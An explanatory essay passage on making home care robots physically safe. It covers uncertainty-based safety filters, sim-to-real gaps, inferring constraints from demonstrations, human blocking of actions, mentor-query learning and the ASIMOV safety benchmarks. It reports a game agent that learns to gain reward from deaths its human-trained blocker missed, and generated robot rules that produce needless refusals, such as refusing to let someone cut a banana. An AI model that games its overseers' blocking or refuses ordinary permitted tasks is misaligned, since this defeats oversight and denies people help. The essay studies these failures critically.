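A harder task gave weaker results. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of attempts. A filter that learned only from successes and treated everything unfamiliar as unsafe reduced this to 28%. An ordinary latent filter trained with examples of failure got 30%, and UNISafe, which combined such examples with an estimate of uncertainty, got 20%. Seo and colleagues conclude that successes alone are not enough in complex settings. For a test with a real arm and a Jenga tower, they included 90 failures among 720 training runs. Knocking over a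 Jenga tower hurts no one, but collecting 90 real examples of broken wrists would mean injuring people.

ReQueST and UNISafe use uncertainty in opposite ways. ReQueST searches its world model for behaviour it is uncertain about, because asking a person about imagined behaviour is harmless. UNISafe steers the robot away from uncertain situations in the real world, where trying them could hurt someone. A home robot could reasonably use both methods, avoiding uncertain situations during the day and asking a person about them at night.

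### Confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, in which case they won't disagree and there will be no warning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster than anything in the recordings. The networks' predictions still agreed, so UNISafe's uncertainty measure stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

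Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the predictions have just been. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the new images:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

It sets a radius around the next prediction based on recent errors, aiming for the actual state to fall outside that radius only about one time in five. It then judges the next action by the least safe state within the radius. Accurate predictions keep the radius small, so the filter rarely interferes. As errors grow, the radius grows too, up to a fixed maximum, and the backup policy takes over sooner. In the slippery zone, the backup policy took over soon enough to steer the car around the obstacle.

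They also tested the filter on a real arm that tips a tomato out of a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they compared four filters on recorded throws, some of which had failed. The new filter still rescued many throws when the arm jerked or the camera images arrived late. With late images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many.

This filter can respond to an error only after detecting it. The arm made 15 decisions a second, so if the old man falls in about a second, the filter gets roughly 15 comparisons, and the early ones may all look normal. It starts each run at its most cautious, which helps when something unusual happens right away. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

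Caution can also cause harm. In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under disturbed conditions, but it often stalled because so many states looked unfamiliar. Stalling is fine near a vase, but a robot that stalls halfway through lifting a man out of his chair leaves him hanging on its arm.

### The gap between simulator and home

Things go differently in a simulator than in the world, whether an engineer wrote the simulator or a neural network learned it. Roboticists call this difference the *sim-to-real gap*. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another, and counted how many it reached in a row, up to 50. The median was 50 in the simulator and 13 on the real hand. During training, OpenAI had randomly varied the simulator's friction, weights and other properties so that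 the policy would work across a range of conditions. A policy trained without this variation had a median of 0 on the real hand.

For a robot that touches people, the simulator's model of the human body can be wrong. Suppose the 10-kilogram arm bumps into the old man's chest at the permitted 0.63 metres per second. If his chest is twice as stiff as TS 15066 assumes, the peak force is about 400 newtons instead of 280. Randomly varying the stiffness in simulation helps here too. If the simulator sometimes includes a chest this stiff, and the robot must stay within the force limit every time, it learns to slow to 0.44 metres per second for everybody.

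OpenAI could measure the gap between its simulator and reality by letting the real robot hand drop the block, but measuring that gap for injuries would mean injuring people. Tests on volunteers, animal tissue and donated bodies can check parts of the model, but a robot maker can't confirm that a grip that breaks a simulated wrist one time in a thousand would break real wrists equally often.

The maker can check whether the robot behaves dangerously. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used Veo, Google's video-generating model, to predict what a robot would do in pictures of a tabletop edited to include a hazard. The ASIMOV benchmarks similarly test AI models with generated images and videos of accidents. In one of the Veo scenes, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the predicted gripper touched a human hand on its way to the block. When the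 researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, they saw the unsafe behaviours Veo had predicted. The video shows that the gripper touches the hand, but a person or an injury model is still needed to determine whether the touch would hurt.

### Simulations made by Argon

Engineers used to build most simulated scenes by hand, which limited how many a robot could practise in. General AI models now do some of this work. For its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials from one scene recorded with real cameras, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Developers combined the trials with real demonstrations, and robots learned more quickly to handle new objects and scenes.

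Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Argon builds such *digital twins* from a robot's camera images, video from a camera worn by a person, or a sketch on paper. In one demonstration, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to throw drinks cans into a pedal bin. Before Spot stepped on the real pedal, Argon built a working copy of the bin in MuJoCo and practised there, including balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth.

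A home robot could prepare for the old man in the same way. It could film his living room, build a simulated copy, and practise catching him there from every chair, with his walking stick and the loose rug in the right places. The robot can push the real rug with its foot to check whether the copy slides too easily, but it can't test the copy of his forearm that way. Cameras show how long the arm is and how it bends, but not how brittle the bone is or whether he takes a blood thinner that makes him bruise easily. His doctor may know both, but somebody would have to enter them into the simulation.

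## Learning from demonstrations, interventions and mentors

Carers steady frail people, hand them hot drinks and sort their medicines every day, mostly without injuring anyone. They know a lot about what hurts people, even if they couldn't write it down as a formula or enter it into a simulator. A robot can learn from them by watching them work, letting them stop it before it does something dangerous, or asking them what to do.

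### What careful people never show

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to record people doing a task and train a policy to do the same. *Trial without Error* notes that such a policy starts out much safer than a random one, but that any deviation from what the person would have done can lead to an unsafe action. The recordings don't show this danger. A skilled carer never drops tea in the old man's lap, so a robot that learns only from her may not know that tea can spill.

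*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows how badly this can go, using an agent that has to cross an 8 by 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells are unsafe, and at each step the agent has a 20% chance of moving at random. Even an optimal expert enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6% of the time. The learner received 10,000 of this expert's demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

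The learner looked for a reward function that would explain the moves, rather than copying them directly. It represented the reward as a weighted sum of a few features of each cell, then worked out the best policy for that reward. It correctly learned that the goal was valuable, but it gave the unsafe cells about the same reward as their neighbours. Its policy entered the unsafe cells 82.6% of the time.

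The expert fails in a quarter of its attempts, but all 10,000 demonstrations are clean, so the failures must have been left out. A care home would create the same gap if it deleted every clip of an accident before giving its recordings to a robot maker.

Zhou and Li generate the missing failures by calculation. A program called a model checker works out how likely a policy is to enter an unsafe cell. If the probability is above a chosen limit, the program lists paths by which the policy gets there. The learner then looks for a policy that stays close to the expert's behaviour and far from those paths. With the limit at 20%, the new policy entered unsafe cells 19.0% of the time. With the limit at 5%, it did so 4.2% of the time, much less often than the expert. But the model checker needs the exact probabilities of every move and a list of the unsafe cells, so somebody must already have decided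 what counts as an accident.

### Inferring a danger from a detour

Careful people's behaviour gives clues about what they avoid. If everyone in a house takes the long way round the kitchen, there is probably something wrong with the short way. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method starts with a model of the task that includes a reward, such as for arriving quickly, but no hidden constraints. It assumes that people take a path ξ with a probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the path's total reward. People are therefore more likely to take better paths, but they don't always take the best one.

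If C is a set of forbidden states, only paths that avoid C remain possible. The likelihood of a set D of N demonstrations is then

P(D | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C)ᴺ

where the product runs over the demonstrations and Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over every path that avoids C. If even one demonstration enters C, the likelihood is 0. The product on top doesn't depend on C, so the best explanation is the set that removes the most attractive paths nobody took, while keeping all the paths that somebody did take.

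A kitchen has three routes from the table to the sink. The shortest is 3 metres and passes close to a hot stove, another is 5 metres and goes round the table, and the third is 6 metres and goes through the hall. Each metre reduces the reward by 1 point. Ten people in a row go round the table.

| | Nothing forbidden | Stove route forbidden | Stove route and hall forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the stove | 84% | 0 | 0 |
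| Chance of going round the table | 11% | 73% | 100% |
| Chance of using the hall | 4% | 27% | 0 |
| Likelihood that all ten go round the table | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | 1 |

The ten detours are more than 100 million times as likely if the stove route is forbidden than if it is allowed. So the robot can infer that it should keep away from the stove, even though nobody has been burned.

The last column shows the method's weakness. Forbidding the hall as well multiplies the likelihood by another 23, although nothing is wrong with the hall. The highest likelihood always comes from forbidding everything nobody has done. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, beginning with the one that explains most, and stop when the next would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the observed behaviour. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the stove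 constraint reduces by 1.86 and the hall constraint by 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 would keep only the stove constraint, but the 0.1 they used in their experiments would keep both. If one more person walked through the hall, the likelihood of any ban on it would drop to 0.

The researchers divided a floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people crossing it while it was empty. They then tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle in the same space. The method found the obstacle but also forbade three empty squares. In a simulated grid, such false alarms became rarer with more demonstrations.

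In the same grid, the method missed a forbidden move that would have taken the agent away from its goal, because nobody would have made that move anyway. The method can detect a danger only if it lies on a path people would otherwise take, which is a serious limit for a robot that needs to learn about injury. People have no reason to press a hot iron against someone's arm, so a robot can learn almost nothing from the absence of that act in the recordings.

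### When a habit looks like a danger

The method treats any behaviour that the reward can't explain as evidence of a constraint. The family may go round the table because the cat likes to sleep near the stove, or because they got used to it when a cupboard stood in the way. Either way, the robot would forbid the stove route. A false ban usually adds only a few steps, but it can be dangerous. If carers always take the old man's left arm because his chair stands against a wall on the right, the robot may conclude that it must never touch his right arm, and fail to catch him when he falls to that side.

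More varied recordings help to separate habits from dangers. If people walk straight past the stove on mornings when it is cold, a ban on the place no longer explains their detours, but a ban on going near hot surfaces still does. Scobee and Sastry's method can consider features like heat if the designer includes them and the robot can measure them.

This could work for the pills too. If his wife's box is on the nearer shelf, anyone fetching the old man's medicine could save a few steps by taking hers, but nobody does. If the boxes never move, the robot may learn only that the nearer shelf is forbidden. If someone swaps them and people still bring him his own box, a better explanation is that the name on the box must match the person.

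*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) made constraint inference more realistic by extending it to actions with uncertain outcomes. Its method also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts, such as the chance of a spill when a carer fills a cup nearly to the brim. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also built on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, but replaced their growing list of constraints with a neural network.

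*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates between two stages. In the first, a policy learns to collect as much reward as the current constraint allows. In the second, a classifier learns to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. Because the method relies on the policy entering states the expert would avoid, this training is acceptable in a simulator but not next to an elderly person.

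Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to avoid such trips. They point out that even methods that learn only from existing recordings have needed some of behaviour that may have been unsafe. Their method first uses safe demonstrations to learn how actions change the situation. It then generates small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't make these changes, the method treats them as probably forbidden.

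It also draws on the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which are equations that hold at the best solution within a set of limits. For a single action u, such as the force of a grip, with reward r(u) and a constraint c(u) ≤ 0, they are

r′(u) = λ · c′(u), with λ ≥ 0 and λ · c(u) = 0

If the person is not at the limit, c(u) is below 0, so λ must be 0 and no small change in the grip would increase the reward. So if a slightly firmer grip would increase the reward, λ must be above 0 and the person must be exactly at the limit. For example, if a carer always stops at 80 newtons, although a firmer grip would get people out of their chairs faster, the robot can infer a limit at 80 newtons.

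In simulated robot tasks, this method learned constraints more safely and from less data than earlier methods based on recordings. But the main version requires a known reward, and the inference is sound only if the expert performs about as well as the limit allows. If the carer stops at 80 newtons because her wrist aches, for example, the robot will wrongly conclude that 80 newtons is the most the old man can safely take.

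A robot also has to judge situations that no demonstration covers. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise methods that score each step by how closely it resembles the demonstrations and then multiply the scores. A path of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets only 0.37, so the robot may avoid almost anything new. Yet it can still choose a step that scores 0.5 if the reward is large enough. In their algorithm, SafeQIL, the robot judges steps individually and tries to keep the value of an unfamiliar situation below that of the closest demonstrated one. This encourages it to return to familiar situations without deterring it from every new step. However, SafeQIL learns partly from the robot's own practice, which could injure people outside a simulator.

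A robot can also request the demonstrations it would learn the most from. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports tests of this approach on a real seven-joint arm, using no examples of broken constraints.

### Blocking bad actions

Demonstrations don't show what people would think of actions the robot comes up with itself. In the experiments for *Trial without Error*, a person watched an agent learn a video game and blocked every disastrous action before it took effect. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking permanently, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours.

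The experimenters chose one kind of disaster for each of three games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A last-moment change of action could prevent any of these. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong network even stopped an agent that had been rewarded in earlier training for moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen.

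Road Runner was harder because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the easy first level and scores extra points. The agent therefore gained from any death that the network failed to block. After 16 million frames of play, it found such a death by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The experimenters spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the network. This reduced the average rate to one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without supervision. Similarly, a home robot rewarded for speed could learn whichever rough grips its blocking network fails to recognise.

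The time a person has to spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted disasters that the network needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted disaster. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A home robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and attempts one dangerous grip among them would need four months of supervision.

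Blocking works well for the pills. The old man's wife knows which medicine each of them takes, so she can stop the robot at the shelf, hours before any sensor could detect harm. She can also stop it from handing over tea that is still steaming. The grip is harder, because a robot's hand can close before she can react. The experimenters slowed the games down for their human supervisor. A robot can practise its grip slowly too, but not when someone is actually falling.

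Developers now use human takeovers to train real robots, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control. ThriftyDAgger bases this decision on how new and risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot can learn even if the person's correction is clumsy. With most such methods, a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent but keeps human takeover as a backstop, and the Road Runner result is a good reason to do so.

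### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A supervisor spends most of the time watching a robot do nothing wrong. Supervision would take less time if the robot worked alone and asked for help when it needed it. Plaut and colleagues, who posed the Heaven or Hell puzzle, prove that a robot can learn this way even if some mistakes are irreversible and it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

Their main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They describe each situation s by n numbers. Let π(s) be what the mentor would do in s, and μ(s, a) the probability that action a avoids disaster there. For any two situations s and s′,

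|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between them and L is a constant. For example, a mentor might show the robot how to hold a forearm 25 centimetres round. If L is 0.01 per centimetre, using the same grip on an arm of 24 centimetres changes the chance of avoiding injury by at most one percentage point. On a child's arm of 15 centimetres, the change could be ten points.

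At each step, an ordinary learning program proposes an action. The robot then searches its record of earlier questions for cases where the mentor chose the same action. If the closest case is within a distance ε of the present situation, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the answer to its record. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning program keeps improving. The robot therefore asks for help even in a familiar room if it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation.

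*Regret* is the difference between the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point and the reward the robot actually collects. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time, and their averages per step shrink towards 0.

Average regret can fall while the total rises without limit, so a falling average could still allow many injuries if each unit of regret is a broken wrist. But the proof also shows that the robot's extra risk of disaster compared with the mentor, added up over all T steps, shrinks towards 0 as T grows. This is possible because the robot knows T in advance and sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The longer it is going to work, the more closely a situation has to match an earlier one before the robot acts alone.

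The number of questions depends heavily on n. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the exponent in one dimension is 3/4 and the robot asks about 32,000 questions, or on 3% of steps. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22 and it asks about 534,000, or on 53% of steps. At 10,000 movements a day, a million steps take 100 days, so the mentor would answer about 320 questions a day in one dimension and 5,300 in ten. To ask on only 3% of steps in ten dimensions, the robot would need about 10³³ steps, which is far more than the number of seconds since the universe began (about 4 × 10¹⁷).

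The number of questions grows so fast because the robot needs examples near every situation it might meet. If one number between 0 and 1 describes a situation, ten examples spaced 0.1 apart cover the whole range, but if it takes ten such numbers, the robot needs ten billion examples. These are worst-case upper limits, and most combinations of ten numbers never occur in a home. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions, but they write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

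One reason is that the robot has to measure similarity perfectly. If it gives too little weight to the name on the box, it will confuse the old man's pills with his wife's, as a latent safety filter would, and bring him the wrong ones without asking. Plaut and colleagues give the similar example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different.

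### Asking to learn and asking to be sure

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that is more likely to hand control to a mentor the more it expects to learn. Mentee assigns probabilities to many possible worlds and many possible mentors. It then calculates how much these probabilities would change on average if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control falls to 0.

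Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. It can also do better, since it chooses its own actions when the mentor isn't in control. They tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored by themselves.

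The proof doesn't rule out Mentee causing a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. If Mentee is wrongly sure that a grip is harmless, it may squeeze because it expects to learn little from the mentor.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a stricter approach, in which the robot delegates to an advisor whenever it isn't sure that an action is safe. The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the robot lets the advisor choose instead.

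Kosoy assumes that the advisor never does anything that permanently reduces what the robot can achieve, which makes relying on the advisor safe. If the advisor also has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the robot comes close to optimal behaviour, even if the advisor is usually mediocre. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the robot will match the mentor's performance.

Kosoy's robot may also need far fewer answers. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the discount factor. For a robot that looks about a million steps ahead, this is only about 32, ignoring constants. But those constants include the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which is more than 30,000 for a thousand hypotheses. The analysis also requires a finite number of situations, while a robot in a home rarely sees exactly the same scene twice.

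### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

A mentor's mistake can do lasting damage to what the robot learns. If one of the recorded demonstrations shows a visitor squeezing past the hot stove, Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer forbid that route. Under Kosoy's rule, if the old man's wife once hands him the wrong box, the robot discards every hypothesis under which she would never do so. It may then treat the wrong box as safe whenever it is in the same situation. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but they then guarantee only that the robot will be about as safe as the mentor.

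Someone can also be a safe mentor without being a safe supervisor. Cohen and colleagues prefer having the person block the robot's actions if they can recognise dangerous ones as they arise, because blocking interferes less with the robot. But they expect that people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar. It has never occurred to the old man's wife to crush one of his slow-release tablets into his tea. If the robot did it to help him swallow the tablet, she might see nothing wrong and let it continue, although crushing the tablet could release the whole dose at once.

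The theory also assumes that the robot can wait for the mentor's answer. This is reasonable for pills, and a delay makes the tea safer because it cools. But a fall lasts about a second, and the supervisor in the Pong experiment needed 0.8 seconds to judge one observation. The robot therefore has to learn in advance how to catch the old man, perhaps by asking about simulated falls.

At night, when his wife is asleep, the robot may get no answer. It can leave the pills on the shelf until morning if a late dose is harmless, but if he is falling, doing nothing may be the worst choice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a mentor could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, just as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents try to arrange their surroundings so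 that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. However, a robot that learns this way near people could injure one of them.

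## Learning from records of other people's injuries

When nobody is awake to answer its questions, a robot can still learn from what people have written. Amodei and colleagues give the example of learning about tigers from a book instead of buying a tiger. People have already hurt themselves in most of the common ways and described it in hospital notes, medicine leaflets and news stories. A model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures therefore starts with second-hand knowledge of danger. Without ever having held a cup or a tablet, it can predict that water from a kettle that has just clicked off will scald, and that one person's blood pressure tablets may make another person faint.

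This helps most with the tea and the pills, whose dangers the robot's force sensors can't detect. But developers have to find out how well a model can identify such dangers, and whether a robot that can identify them acts accordingly.

### From the emergency room to a test question

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which are large sets of questions about danger. The paper uses *semantic safety* to mean the many common-sense rules that depend on what things are. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

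Some of the questions come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects about 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. Each report has a short description, a diagnosis code and details such as the patient's age. In one report, a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. In another, which is similar to the case of the pills, a mother gave her ten-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye by mistake.

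Sermanet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn 338,265 injury cases from 2023 into short scenarios, told by the injured person or somebody nearby, such as a parent. The model also added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a 68-year-old woman can't reach the top shelf of her closet and fetches a kitchen chair. The proposed action is to stand on the very edge of the chair. To make some questions harder, the model added a fact that should reverse the answer.

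Hospital reports have no pictures, so Sermanet and colleagues created pictures of dangerous scenes by editing harmless ones. They started with video frames of ordinary homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, a demolition robot is allowed to pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing away dinner is not. The researchers compare this process to nightmares, which may help people rehearse rare dangers.

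A model can often recognise a bad instruction without looking at the picture, because some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, are dangerous in almost any scene. The researchers therefore photographed some scenes themselves and wrote instructions whose safety depends on what is in the scene, such as "Place finger under this".

Finally, people judged whether the instructions were undesirable, supplying 1,140 labels, all for the validation questions. The training questions contain more than 2.9 million instructions and no human labels. A model wrote most of the material, so dangers that it couldn't generate examples of are probably missing. But Gemini had no obvious advantage on questions it had written. On the hospital scenarios, it agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time, compared with 90.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

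### A constitution for a robot

For each altered picture, Sermanet and colleagues also had the model write robot rules that would prevent the bad outcome, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program then went through the long list and kept a rule only if the earlier ones didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. The finished list is a *constitution*, which developers put at the start of the model's instructions. The researchers used the hospital reports only for test questions, not for rules.

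The model could then amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Amending doesn't always help. After ten rounds, the amended versions of Asimov's three laws matched people's judgments less often than the originals did.

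With the best of 339 constitutions, the model agreed with the human labels 84.3% of the time, averaged over two conditions. It scored 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% when the experimenters had reversed its judgments of good and bad, so that it had to rely on the written rules. Without a constitution, it scored 83.6% in normal use and 33.6% in the reversed condition.

In normal use, the best constitution added only about four points. The three words "Do no harm" did nearly as well, at 86.3%. Most of the knowledge was already in the model, and the rules mainly prompted the model to use it. Detailed rules matter much more if the model may be unreliable, but they take more computation. The robot's model would have to process all of the best constitution's roughly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A shorter version, with 32 rules and 12,545 characters, averaged 82.3%.

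People can read and change written rules. A care home could require a human supervisor for certain jobs, and the old man's wife could delete rules that make no sense in her kitchen. She would probably need to, since the generated rules included one against touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live test, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. Another rule requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", which is sensible for the pills, but the old man would fall while the robot waited for an answer. Sermanet and colleagues intended these constitutions for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

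### Judging what an action will do

A robot needs to do more than recognise dangerous situations, because it also has to choose actions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested these further abilities in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a new benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. They started from hospital reports again, because waiting for enough robot accidents would be slow and involve a lot of human suffering. One model wrote scenarios and actions, another criticised them, and five people answered questions about each scenario. The researchers dropped scenarios on which people disagreed too much, which left 319.

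One of the reports describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model has to choose the most likely injury, here poisoning, from four options and rate its severity. It then has to judge whether an action, such as telling the grandmother about the pill, would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged, and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards.

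GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, three of the leading models in September 2025, averaged 92.3% accuracy in naming the likely injury and 88.7% in judging whether the danger was severe. But the top score was 74% for judging the effect of an action and 66% for judging the danger that remained afterwards.

This drop matters because the harder questions are closer to the concept of harm. To answer them, a model must compare what will happen after an action with what would have happened without it, as Richens and colleagues' formula does. The models did much better than chance. Scored against the human labels, a model that always answered "unchanged" would have got 38%, and one that always predicted a severe injury afterwards would have got 34%.

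Still, a model can score 74% and make the worst kind of mistake, which is to miss an action that increases the risk. Only 41 of the 319 actions did, so a model could miss all of them and still score 87%. The scenarios also reveal little about false alarms, because the raters found an injury likely in all but six. A model that expected an injury in every scenario would lose few points, but in a home it would often interrupt safe activities such as drinking tea.

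Models were worse at recognising risks in video than in text. Jindal and colleagues generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds and kept 287, of which 94 showed a realistic danger of injury. Accuracy was 40% lower than with text for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. The models also had to find the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of its answers, but its average error was 0.75 seconds, and a robot that late may start to move only when a falling person is almost on the floor.

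Models did worst when they had to account for the robot's own body. In 164 pictures, a model had to point to objects that a robot could handle under a stated limit, such as a maximum of 10 kilograms per arm. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Mistakes were most common when the limit involved the gripper's shape or type. Jindal and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too little information about the limits of robot hardware. This is plausible, since people have written far more about household hazards such as hot pans than about what a two-fingered gripper can't hold.

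This was at least partly fixable. Jindal and colleagues retrained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 more pictures with worked answers, which listed every object, marked whether each one met the limit, and pointed only to those that did. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to penalise the model for pointing at forbidden objects. Its errors in this training were only misplaced dots on pictures. The retrained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models, and its written reasoning was half as long.

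### From a benchmark to a working robot

These scores are more than a year old, and Google DeepMind has released several robot models since. Its "ER" models, for "embodied reasoning", observe the scene, plan the task and send instructions to other models that move the robot. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the ER models were better at identifying injury risks than the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The April release was also better than its predecessor at choosing objects a robot could safely handle.

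It can also read instruments, with a success rate of up to 93%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model's successor, ER 2, can also read digital displays and liquid thermometers. This could help with the tea, because a robot that can read a thermometer in the cup doesn't need a heat-sensitive hand.

In July 2026, the company introduced ER 2 and a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests decisions during a task. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to what happens in a home than a multiple-choice question about poisoning, because when the old man says "bring me my pills", the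 robot has to notice any danger without being asked about it.

ER 2 can also stop a humanoid when someone comes near and resume work once the area is clear. This suits a robot sorting parts in a factory, but a robot that helps a man out of his chair always has somebody near it, so it needs to judge the contact instead of avoiding it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature for stopping near people in the earlier version 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

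Timing is also still a problem. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average in a test of finding the exact moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. If a kettle fills a quarter-litre cup in five seconds, that error means pouring about 48 millilitres too much or too little boiling water.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Google trained it to detect people, babies, pets, and fire and chemical hazards. The system also reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot moves. According to Infobae, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

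That is a large improvement, but it also implies that the earlier rate was low. The new rate can't exceed 100%, so the robots had safely completed at most 70% of tasks near people if the rate rose by 43% of its previous value, or at most 57% if it rose by 43 percentage points. Infobae reports only the increases, so the new rate could still be far below 100%.

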